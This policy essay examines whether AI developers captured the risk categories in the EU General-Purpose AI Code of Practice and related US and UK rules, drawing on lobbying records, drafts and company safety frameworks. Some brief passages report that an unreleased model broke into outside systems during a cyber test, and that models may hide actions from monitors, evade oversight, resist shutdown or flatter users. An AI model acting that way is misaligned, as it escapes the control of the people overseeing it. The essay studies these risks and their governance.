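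Some participants had wanted the drafters to give more weight to risks with stronger evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the chairs that their list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, similarly warned in *EU AI Act* that the more speculative categories would draw resources away from risks with better recent evidence. Hugging Face was among the companies invited to the provider workshops, so the developers did not all agree on what the Code should cover.

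The second draft introduced the division between systemic risks, which providers had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination was still in the first group. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to EU member states asking for its assessment to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the papers used identical wording and concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions. Two competitors are very unlikely to have chosen the same words independently, but a trade association could also have supplied both with the text.

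In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional group. A provider would need to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

This change meets section 2's test for a suspicious omission. Independent groups wanted the category, assessing it would have cost developers money, and the drafters removed it from the mandatory list after two developers had asked them to. The lobbying papers provide evidence of intent, which is usually the hardest part of a capture claim to prove, but they do not establish that they caused the change. The chairs could also rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, since bias is not specific to the most advanced models, but that reading was open to dispute. Eight current and former members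 of the European Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern" about the change.

The chairs' explanation is too general to settle the matter. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had mainly streamlined the structure, clarified the text and added essential details. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they had warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. Comparing drafts can therefore show when a category moved, but not reliably what the chairs thought of the passages they left unchanged.

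Microsoft also tried and failed to have manipulation removed from the mandatory list. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from April 2025, the company argued that manipulation was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and that it was hard to measure by testing the model alone because it depended heavily on the product built around the model. It also pointed out that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage providers to consider manipulation as a risk factor instead.

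The study of safety benchmarks for the Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Microsoft's point about measurement, since it found no test that covered manipulation on the scale the Code addresses. But if regulators required only what companies could already measure, existing tests, many of them written by developers, would determine which dangers the law covers. The drafters kept harmful manipulation as a mandatory risk, so they accepted a legal argument about discrimination but rejected a very similar one about manipulation. One possible reason is that a more capable model may be more persuasive, while bias does not depend on advanced abilities in the same way.

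### How the lobbying papers reached governments

Microsoft's papers are public because German law requires lobbyists to file such documents. An entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists seven papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to federal ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. Two went to the economics ministry in June 2025, a few weeks before the final Code came out.

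Microsoft sent its earlier papers to the ministry after the deadlines for written comments had passed. The European Commission had asked for comments on the second draft by 15 January 2025, and Microsoft wrote to the ministry about that draft on 10 February. Comments on the third draft were due by 30 March, and Microsoft sent the ministry its paper on that draft on 8 April. Microsoft may well have sent the chairs the same points before the deadlines. Writing to a national ministry gave it a second chance to influence the Code, because the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve it. A small civil society group with one person following the whole process could hardly lobby 27 governments as well.

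Companies also had leverage because signing was voluntary and they could threaten to refuse. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. An unnamed civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The drafters therefore had to make the text acceptable to at least some of the companies it was meant to restrain. The US government added to the pressure by writing to the Commission to oppose the Code. The threat of refusing did not always get results, though, and Meta announced that it would not sign the final version.

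### Numbers that disappeared and tests that stayed

The first draft proposed dividing each general measure into more specific sub-measures, with key performance indicators (KPIs) under these so that the AI Office could check whether a provider had complied. The chairs illustrated how the levels might fit together: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, guided by indicators Z. They wanted indicators that companies could not easily game, and proposed to take account of metrics from government AI institutes and standards bodies. This would have given public bodies some say over the metric as well as the category.

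Industry objected strongly to the draft indicators. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft opposed a requirement to commit a set percentage of engineering hours to safety work, arguing that it would lock in current methods instead of encouraging automated ones. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another paper in the German register, warned that the indicators would create perverse incentives and distract from real safety.

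Microsoft was probably right about engineering hours. A company that automates its red teaming may test a model more thoroughly with half the staff time, which would register as a decline under a quota. Hours measure effort rather than results, so they are the kind of misleading proxy the chairs had said they wanted to avoid. The final Code has no KPIs. It requires adequate resources and state-of-the-art methods but lets providers choose the tests. The drafters had good reasons to drop bad indicators, but did not replace them with better ones and so left more of the measurement to the companies.

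The companies were less successful with outside testing. Microsoft and the *Summary* both called for it to be voluntary. Microsoft pointed out that the Act allows internal or external testing, that there were few qualified assessors, and that the science of evaluation was "nascent", the word OpenAI had used to the US government in 2023. Microsoft suggested encouraging outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available.

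The final Code normally requires outside evaluators for each systemic risk. Its exceptions, for models similar to a safe reference model and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. The drafters did not adopt the second condition, which would have made the biggest difference because companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have expert staff and could have tested their own models indefinitely.

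| Request | Who made it | Result in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on evidenced harms to fundamental rights | CDT, Hugging Face | Not on the mandatory list |
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination optional | Google, Microsoft | Granted |
| Make harmful manipulation optional | Microsoft | Refused |
| Drop the fixed share of engineering hours | Microsoft | Granted |
| Make outside assessment voluntary | Microsoft and others | Refused, with exceptions |
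| Drop "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Microsoft | Partly granted; evaluators must have suitable access |

Companies fought hardest over copyright. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". On copyright, the third draft replaced a duty to investigate other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. If companies lobby hardest against what they fear most, they worried less about the list of dangerous capabilities than about having to account for their training data.

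Industry groups were only partly satisfied with the outcome. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations had called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and others, welcomed the final version's flexibility and protection of trade secrets. The German association Bitkom (2025) found the final version simpler than the early drafts, but still objected that its testing duties were very broad and vaguely worded. These objections suggest that developers did not write the rules themselves.

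### Evidence in American public comments

Wagner's theory of information capture is about the comments that American agencies receive on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such capture in AI policy. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After removing supplementary attachments, comments shorter than two pages and near-duplicates from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand.

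They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of a given length. In simplified form:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × L

Here L is the logarithm of the comment's word count, measured from the average, and b depends on the kind of commenter. For businesses b is zero, so a business comment of typical length has about four citations. For universities b is 0.876, so a university comment of the same length has nearly ten.

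| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write roughly twice as much as a university to cite as many sources. The gap between universities and businesses is largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that comments alone are a means of information capture.

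Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies have done in public health consultations. More than half of commenters cited themselves at least once, but businesses did not stand out. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, against 38.5% for universities. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with about 16% for businesses. These figures do not match the suggestion in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

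The study has several gaps that bear on Wagner's theory. Wagner was worried about volume, but Tran and colleagues held length constant, which removed much of the effect of volume from their comparison. Businesses that write much longer comments, or comment on many more proposals, could still overwhelm an agency even with fewer citations per page. The study also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company might put technical material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. A developer describing its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, so its comment would look poorly supported in this study, though it might contain the information officials wanted most.

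Tran and colleagues see civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the options before a regulator, because these groups cite many kinds of source. This goes further than the data, since a group can cite many works that all support the same conclusion, and the study did not record which policies the comments favoured. It also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and earlier research that the article reviews suggests that many comments do not. Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

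Companies also influence regulators outside the comment process. Tran and colleagues write that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. By the time an agency asks for comments, officials have usually chosen the subject and the main categories, often after talking to companies. These meetings leave nothing in the public file for researchers to count.

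Comments may have influenced AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidance on misuse. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the second draft is consistent with that claim. The draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk and advises taking existing models into account. Both help companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because these companies can argue that a similar model was already available.

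But the Alliance was only one of many commenters, and others may have made the same request. The draft also still asks companies to protect models from theft and to watch for misuse after release, which is difficult for open developers because anyone can run a copy of the model on their own computer. The Alliance's account of what it asked for and what NIST did is therefore plausible, but it does not establish that NIST acted because the Alliance had asked.

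### What policy experts said about influence

Interviews can cover private conversations that never reach a public file. In the main study of this kind, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They asked what a captured AI policy would look like in the United States and how companies were trying to influence policy.

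| Means of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Information overload ranked last, mentioned by only one interviewee, who cited the large number of industry comments on NIST's risk management framework. Tran and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although the two studies used very different methods. If AI companies are shaping public rules, they probably do so less by overwhelming agencies with information than by getting officials to start from the companies' view of the problem.

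Several interviewees described how companies might influence regulation. A British policy expert mentioned workshops where companies tell officials which harms they consider most important. An executive at an American think tank worried that publishing voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. This proved correct, since California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the EU Code, though voluntary, requires one from every company that signs its safety chapter. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them.

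The same staffer explained why companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, because the other side knows the figures better and can always produce more. This comes close to describing capture of measurement. A legislator who accepts a company's metric, even without believing everything the company says, may then have to conduct every later argument on the company's terms.

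There is little evidence on the choice of metrics. Wei and colleagues include it under agenda-setting, but their passage on metrics relies on a single interviewee, an AI ethics researcher. The researcher gave the example of companies treating demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of whether AI is ethical, when it is only a small part of the problem. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns bias rather than the tests for biological weapons or loss of control that the EU Code and government institutes use. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore does not mean that 15 experts said companies set the official metrics.

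The researchers found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, relevant employers, web searches and referrals from people they knew. They looked for a range of backgrounds and political views, and spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each person a table of means of influence before asking which were most relevant, and the table may have prompted some answers. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed, so the counts are probably an accurate record of what people said. But because of how the interviewees were chosen, the counts cannot be used to estimate how common each practice is.

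Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that would keep out competitors, which only three discussed. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that capture has happened. They finished their interviews more than six months before the Commission appointed the Code's chairs, so their experts could describe how companies try to influence policy, but not why discrimination was removed from the Code's mandatory list. The chairs and the company staff who met them in the provider workshops would be the most useful sources on that question.

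## Where regulators and developers disagreed

When a regulator and a developer want the same thing, a shared category could result from either expertise transfer or capture. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the regulator and developer disagree. If developers have captured a rule, it should change whenever they change their minds, but a regulator that is only learning from them should follow them only when they have the better evidence. Manipulation is the most useful case because OpenAI publicly dropped the category while the EU was still drafting its Code of Practice.

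### Manipulation

The trial version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similar frameworks at other companies did not include persuasion. The first draft of the EU Code, from November 2024, listed persuasion and manipulation, so on this point it matched OpenAI's framework but not Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

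On 15 April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off its list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
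- net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The last criterion is a likely candidate, since a propaganda campaign usually takes weeks or months and its opponents can respond. Severity is another, because the harm of a manipulated election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it set the criteria.

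In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

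There is a reasonable case for this approach, because monitoring can uncover a network of fake accounts and no test before release can. Microsoft had made a similar point to the German government a week earlier. But OpenAI had also created a list of "research categories" for risks that did not yet meet its criteria, which included nuclear weapons and self-replication but not persuasion. The LessWrong commentary objected to this omission more than to any other change. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

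The EU did treat harmful manipulation as a matter for regulators. The drafters kept it as one of the four mandatory risks in the final Code of 10 July 2025, despite Microsoft's request and OpenAI's recent decision to stop tracking it. This is good evidence that developers did not control the category. The drafters also do not seem to have simply adopted developers' expertise, since OpenAI had tracked the risk for the longest.

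The drafters may have applied a different standard. Under the AI Act, a harm that doesn't kill thousands of people can still count as a systemic risk if it affects fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI and the drafters could therefore have classified manipulation differently even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), published on 22 September 2025, announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. It credited the company's own research on manipulation and did not mention the Code. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said Google had developed new tests, some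 with human participants.

Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study the following March. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups: a comparison without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model not explicitly steered that way. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. This study comes closer to testing the risk in the Code than most of the tests Vanschoren had found for the European Commission a year earlier.

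It is unclear whether the Code caused Google's change. Both use the name "harmful manipulation", and Google made the change less than two months after agreeing to sign the Code, which requires signatories to set tiers for this risk. But ten Google DeepMind researchers had helped to write the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which already listed persuasion and manipulation. Google also probably began the work before July, because tests with human participants take time to design, though it may not have begun before the Code's first draft. Signing the Code did not by itself lead companies to add the category, since METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies still listed no such category for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had also signed.

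Google could settle the question by giving its reasons. Measure 1.3 of the Code (as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks. The changelog in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives only a date for the September 2025 version.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework lists all four of the Code's risks and describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

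OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it must give the AI Office, so the full version may contain the measurable tiers that the Code requires. But OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, and is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess this one. The Code seems to have led OpenAI to list the category again, but OpenAI does not yet seem to have a way to measure it.

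| Company | Position on manipulation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*; in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but without published tiers |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold, still "exploratory"; tests with human participants |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 |
| Meta | Has not signed the Code; not among the companies METR listed for manipulation in December 2025 |

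Google adopted the regulator's manipulation category but treats manipulation as less urgent than its other risks. It argues that the harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself, both of which count against expensive security for these models. OpenAI may have dropped its persuasion category because it held a stronger version of much the same view.

### Who refused to sign

Meta is the only large American developer known to have rejected the whole Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. In a statement quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), he complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that he said went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose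 AI* (2025), so Meta could have signed the parts it accepted.

At the end of July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to sign only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the whole Code but warned that parts of it might slow AI development in Europe or expose trade secrets.

Industry associations had similar complaints. Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*, reported that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, found the text "overly prescriptive" and thought the copyright section had got worse. The association also said that signatories were worse off than companies that refused to sign. If so, the Commission had offered signatories too little in return for the extra duties, which a regulator captured by industry would be unlikely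 to do.

None of these public objections was mainly about the four mandatory risks, although signing would have required Meta to add loss of control to its framework. The developers may have agreed with the categories, or they may have seen little reason to oppose them when they could set their own tiers. The refusals show that the Code as a whole was not what Meta wanted, but they are weak evidence about how the categories got into it.

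### Public rules in company documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that regulators and developers now borrow from each other. OpenAI took much of its description of the risks from public texts, but kept important parts of the tiers from its own earlier policy.

| Passage in OpenAI's 2026 document | Earlier text with the same or nearly the same wording |
|---|---|
| CBRN: "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | EU Code, 2025 |
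| Cyber offence: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use" | EU Code, 2025 |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident | SB 53 |
| Loss of control: conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" in a human | SB 53 |
| CBRN, tier 2: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "High" level |
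| Cyber offence, tier 3: "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "Critical" level |

The wording about lowering barriers to entry dates from the companies' White House promise of 2023. The Code's drafters added "significantly" to it, and OpenAI has now copied the Code's version.

The new document goes beyond OpenAI's old policy. In 2025 OpenAI tracked self-improvement closely but left deception and self-replication among its research categories. The new document has tiers for loss of control that cover a model's ability to hide what it is doing from the people monitoring it, though OpenAI still calls most of this exploratory. The document also uses a figure of 50 deaths for catastrophe, far below the thousands in OpenAI's own policy. That figure counts only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

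OpenAI accepted the Code's category for nuclear and radiological weapons but published no specific tier for it. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that materials and equipment are already hard to get. This is a better reason than the one it gives for manipulation, because governments control most of the relevant knowledge. A government institute could run the tests for this category itself, and the state would then have the expertise.

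The legal document may have changed OpenAI's paperwork more than its decisions. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability under that older framework. The legal document defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same way, so applying it would probably have led to the same decision. The public rules have therefore obliged OpenAI to report a threshold for cyber offence that it had already chosen.

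Google made quieter changes to its framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts six in the April 2026 version, which was still current in late September. Google does not attribute any of them to a law, but some closely match the Code. Google raised the recommended security for three kinds of dangerous model to protect against insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories of the Code must say how they protect against both groups. Google also promises an early review if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its framework has become inadequate, and the Code's rule on reviews contains the same phrase.

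The same version adds a lower kind of threshold, called a tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google set one for CBRN weapons and another for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Neither public rule sets these levels, so Google can change them. Anthropic can also change its own thresholds, and by August it had updated those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

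Company reports have also begun to resemble the ones the Code requires. Google's report on its latest large model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has a name close to the Code's "Safety and Security Model Report" and covers independent testing as well as Google's own. OpenAI's governance document says only that the company "may" use independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires them.

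OpenAI's most recent changes came from an accident rather than a law. In August 2026, it began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and tightened its controls on network access. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

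The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any training run of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises safeguards by stage. Under this approach, researchers first keep a model in a closed environment, then test its alignment and monitor it closely while staff use it, and add protections against misuse when the public gets access.

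These safeguards apply earlier than the tests in most public rules, at a stage the AI Act may not cover because of its exemption for research. If legislators decide to regulate training, a developer will again have already defined many of the terms. OpenAI will also know more than legislators about what went wrong, so it would be sensible to borrow from it, as long as someone outside the company can examine the records of the accident.

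### When governments narrow the list themselves

Governments have also dropped topics without clear prompting from developers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A month later the White House instructed NIST to drop diversity and other topics.

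Political choice is a third explanation for these changes, besides expertise and capture, and in the American case it is by far the most convincing. The Trump administration was removing diversity programmes across the federal government at the time, including from agencies that have nothing to do with AI. It also had the institute look for censorship in Chinese models, which the frontier developers' safety frameworks did not cover. Both decisions can be explained without lobbying by AI companies.

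The British case is less clear. The government had been in office for seven months and had no comparable campaign against diversity programmes. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name, so it was plainly trying to attract AI companies, which may have influenced its priorities. But the institute still studies human influence and other subjects that most company frameworks leave out.

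A political choice can suit developers even if they did not ask for it. Google and Microsoft were trying to make assessing discrimination optional in the EU in the same months that the American and British governments were losing interest in bias. Carpenter and Moss would not call those governments' decisions regulatory capture without evidence that the industry helped cause them. This difference matters because a new government can openly reverse a political choice, while an industry that has captured a regulator may keep its influence through several elections.

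### What the shared categories leave out

Lists of AI risks that others compiled for other purposes give some idea of what the EU Code's four mandatory risks leave out. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues built from dozens of earlier lists and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Code's four risks mostly belong to two of the domains, misuse by malicious actors and the safety of AI systems themselves. On a generous count, they cover five of the 24 subdomains.

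The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, is closer to the Code. It discusses eight kinds of risk, including all four of the Code's mandatory ones. The others are criminal uses of AI-generated content, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, such as dependence on chatbots.

| Harm | MIT repository | International report, 2026 | EU Code | Thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
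|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | No section of its own | Example to consider | None |
| Lost or worse jobs | Yes | Yes | Only through "economic security", an example to consider | None |
| Dependence and mental health | Yes | Yes | Public mental health is an example to consider | None |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No section of its own | Example to consider | None |

Neither list is fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the international report and one of the groups that drafted the Code, so the overlap between the report and the Code is weaker evidence than it looks. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes the MIT taxonomy as an update of the 2022 list by a DeepMind-led team. The developers knew about these other harms. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 had headings for "economic impacts" and "overreliance", but the governance framework the company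 published three years later included neither.

Public databases of AI incidents have a different bias, because they record only harm that has already happened and been noticed. They are good at capturing fraud with cloned voices or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. They cannot include a pandemic that nobody has caused yet, and they will usually miss gradual harm, such as a student slowly forgetting how to write an essay. Before the summer of 2026, a regulator that relied on them alone would have had little reason to worry about models breaking into other organisations.

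Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and system cards from seven model families, published between 2022 and 2025, for words connected with different dangers, particularly slow harms. The documents covered discrimination from the start, and weapons and cyber attacks became more prominent in the last two years. Deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop using) and addiction to chatbots received very little attention. The researchers also found only 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 at the main AI research conferences of 2025.

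A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant work, such as studies of chatbots that flatter their users, but it would have to miss hundreds of papers to change the result much. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including commercial incentives, the difficulty of detecting gradual harm, and academics who follow the industry's interests. They admit that these explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions.

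The definitions in the safety frameworks also exclude slow harms. OpenAI requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which would probably exclude dependence on a chatbot, since it develops over months and a person may recover. SB 53 has a similar effect because it counts deaths per incident. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, the total would be four times the law's threshold for a catastrophe, but each death would be a separate incident and fall far below it.

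Such limits have a practical reason, since testing a model reveals little about next year's unemployment. Leaving out concentration of power is harder to justify on those grounds, because developers could report their own market share, computing power and government contracts without any new science. They would be the subject of that assessment, so they clearly benefit from its omission. Public evidence shows that developers asked for discrimination to be left out, but there is no such evidence for concentration of power.

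### Catastrophes and present harms

Critics of the shared list argue that it draws attention away from harms for which developers are already answerable. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over their child's conversations with ChatGPT. The next month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. A developer might well prefer to discuss engineered pandemics, which have not yet harmed anyone. One remedy Chalkidis and Søgaard propose for dependence is to encourage people to use AI products less, but they add that companies have no apparent economic reason to do this.

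Defenders reply that the catastrophic categories are the ones that burden developers most. OpenAI interrupted its largest planned training run because of cyber risk, and its 2025 framework requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level. A company that only wanted to distract regulators could have chosen a subject that restricted it less. The categories also have support from people with no commercial interest in them, including specialists in weapons and computer security.

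Both arguments have weaknesses. A catastrophic category may cost developers little more than the tests until a model reaches the threshold, which developers choose. Present harms can be expensive too, as Anthropic's settlement shows. The experts who support the four mandatory risks do not say that the others are unimportant. The international report treats risks to jobs and human autonomy as serious, alongside weapons and loss of control, so its authority supports keeping the four but not excluding other risks.

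In the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted, false information and discrimination were still the most popular safety topics, well ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and cyber attacks. This is some evidence that attention to catastrophes has not displaced other concerns. If it has, it has done so mainly in safety frameworks and the rules that resemble them.

Legislators sometimes deal with other harms in separate laws. Two weeks after SB 53, California adopted a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. European law already prohibits many kinds of discrimination, whether or not a company uses AI. These laws make a short list of catastrophic risks easier to defend, but they do much less about dependence that never becomes a crisis, or about jobs that disappear gradually across the economy.
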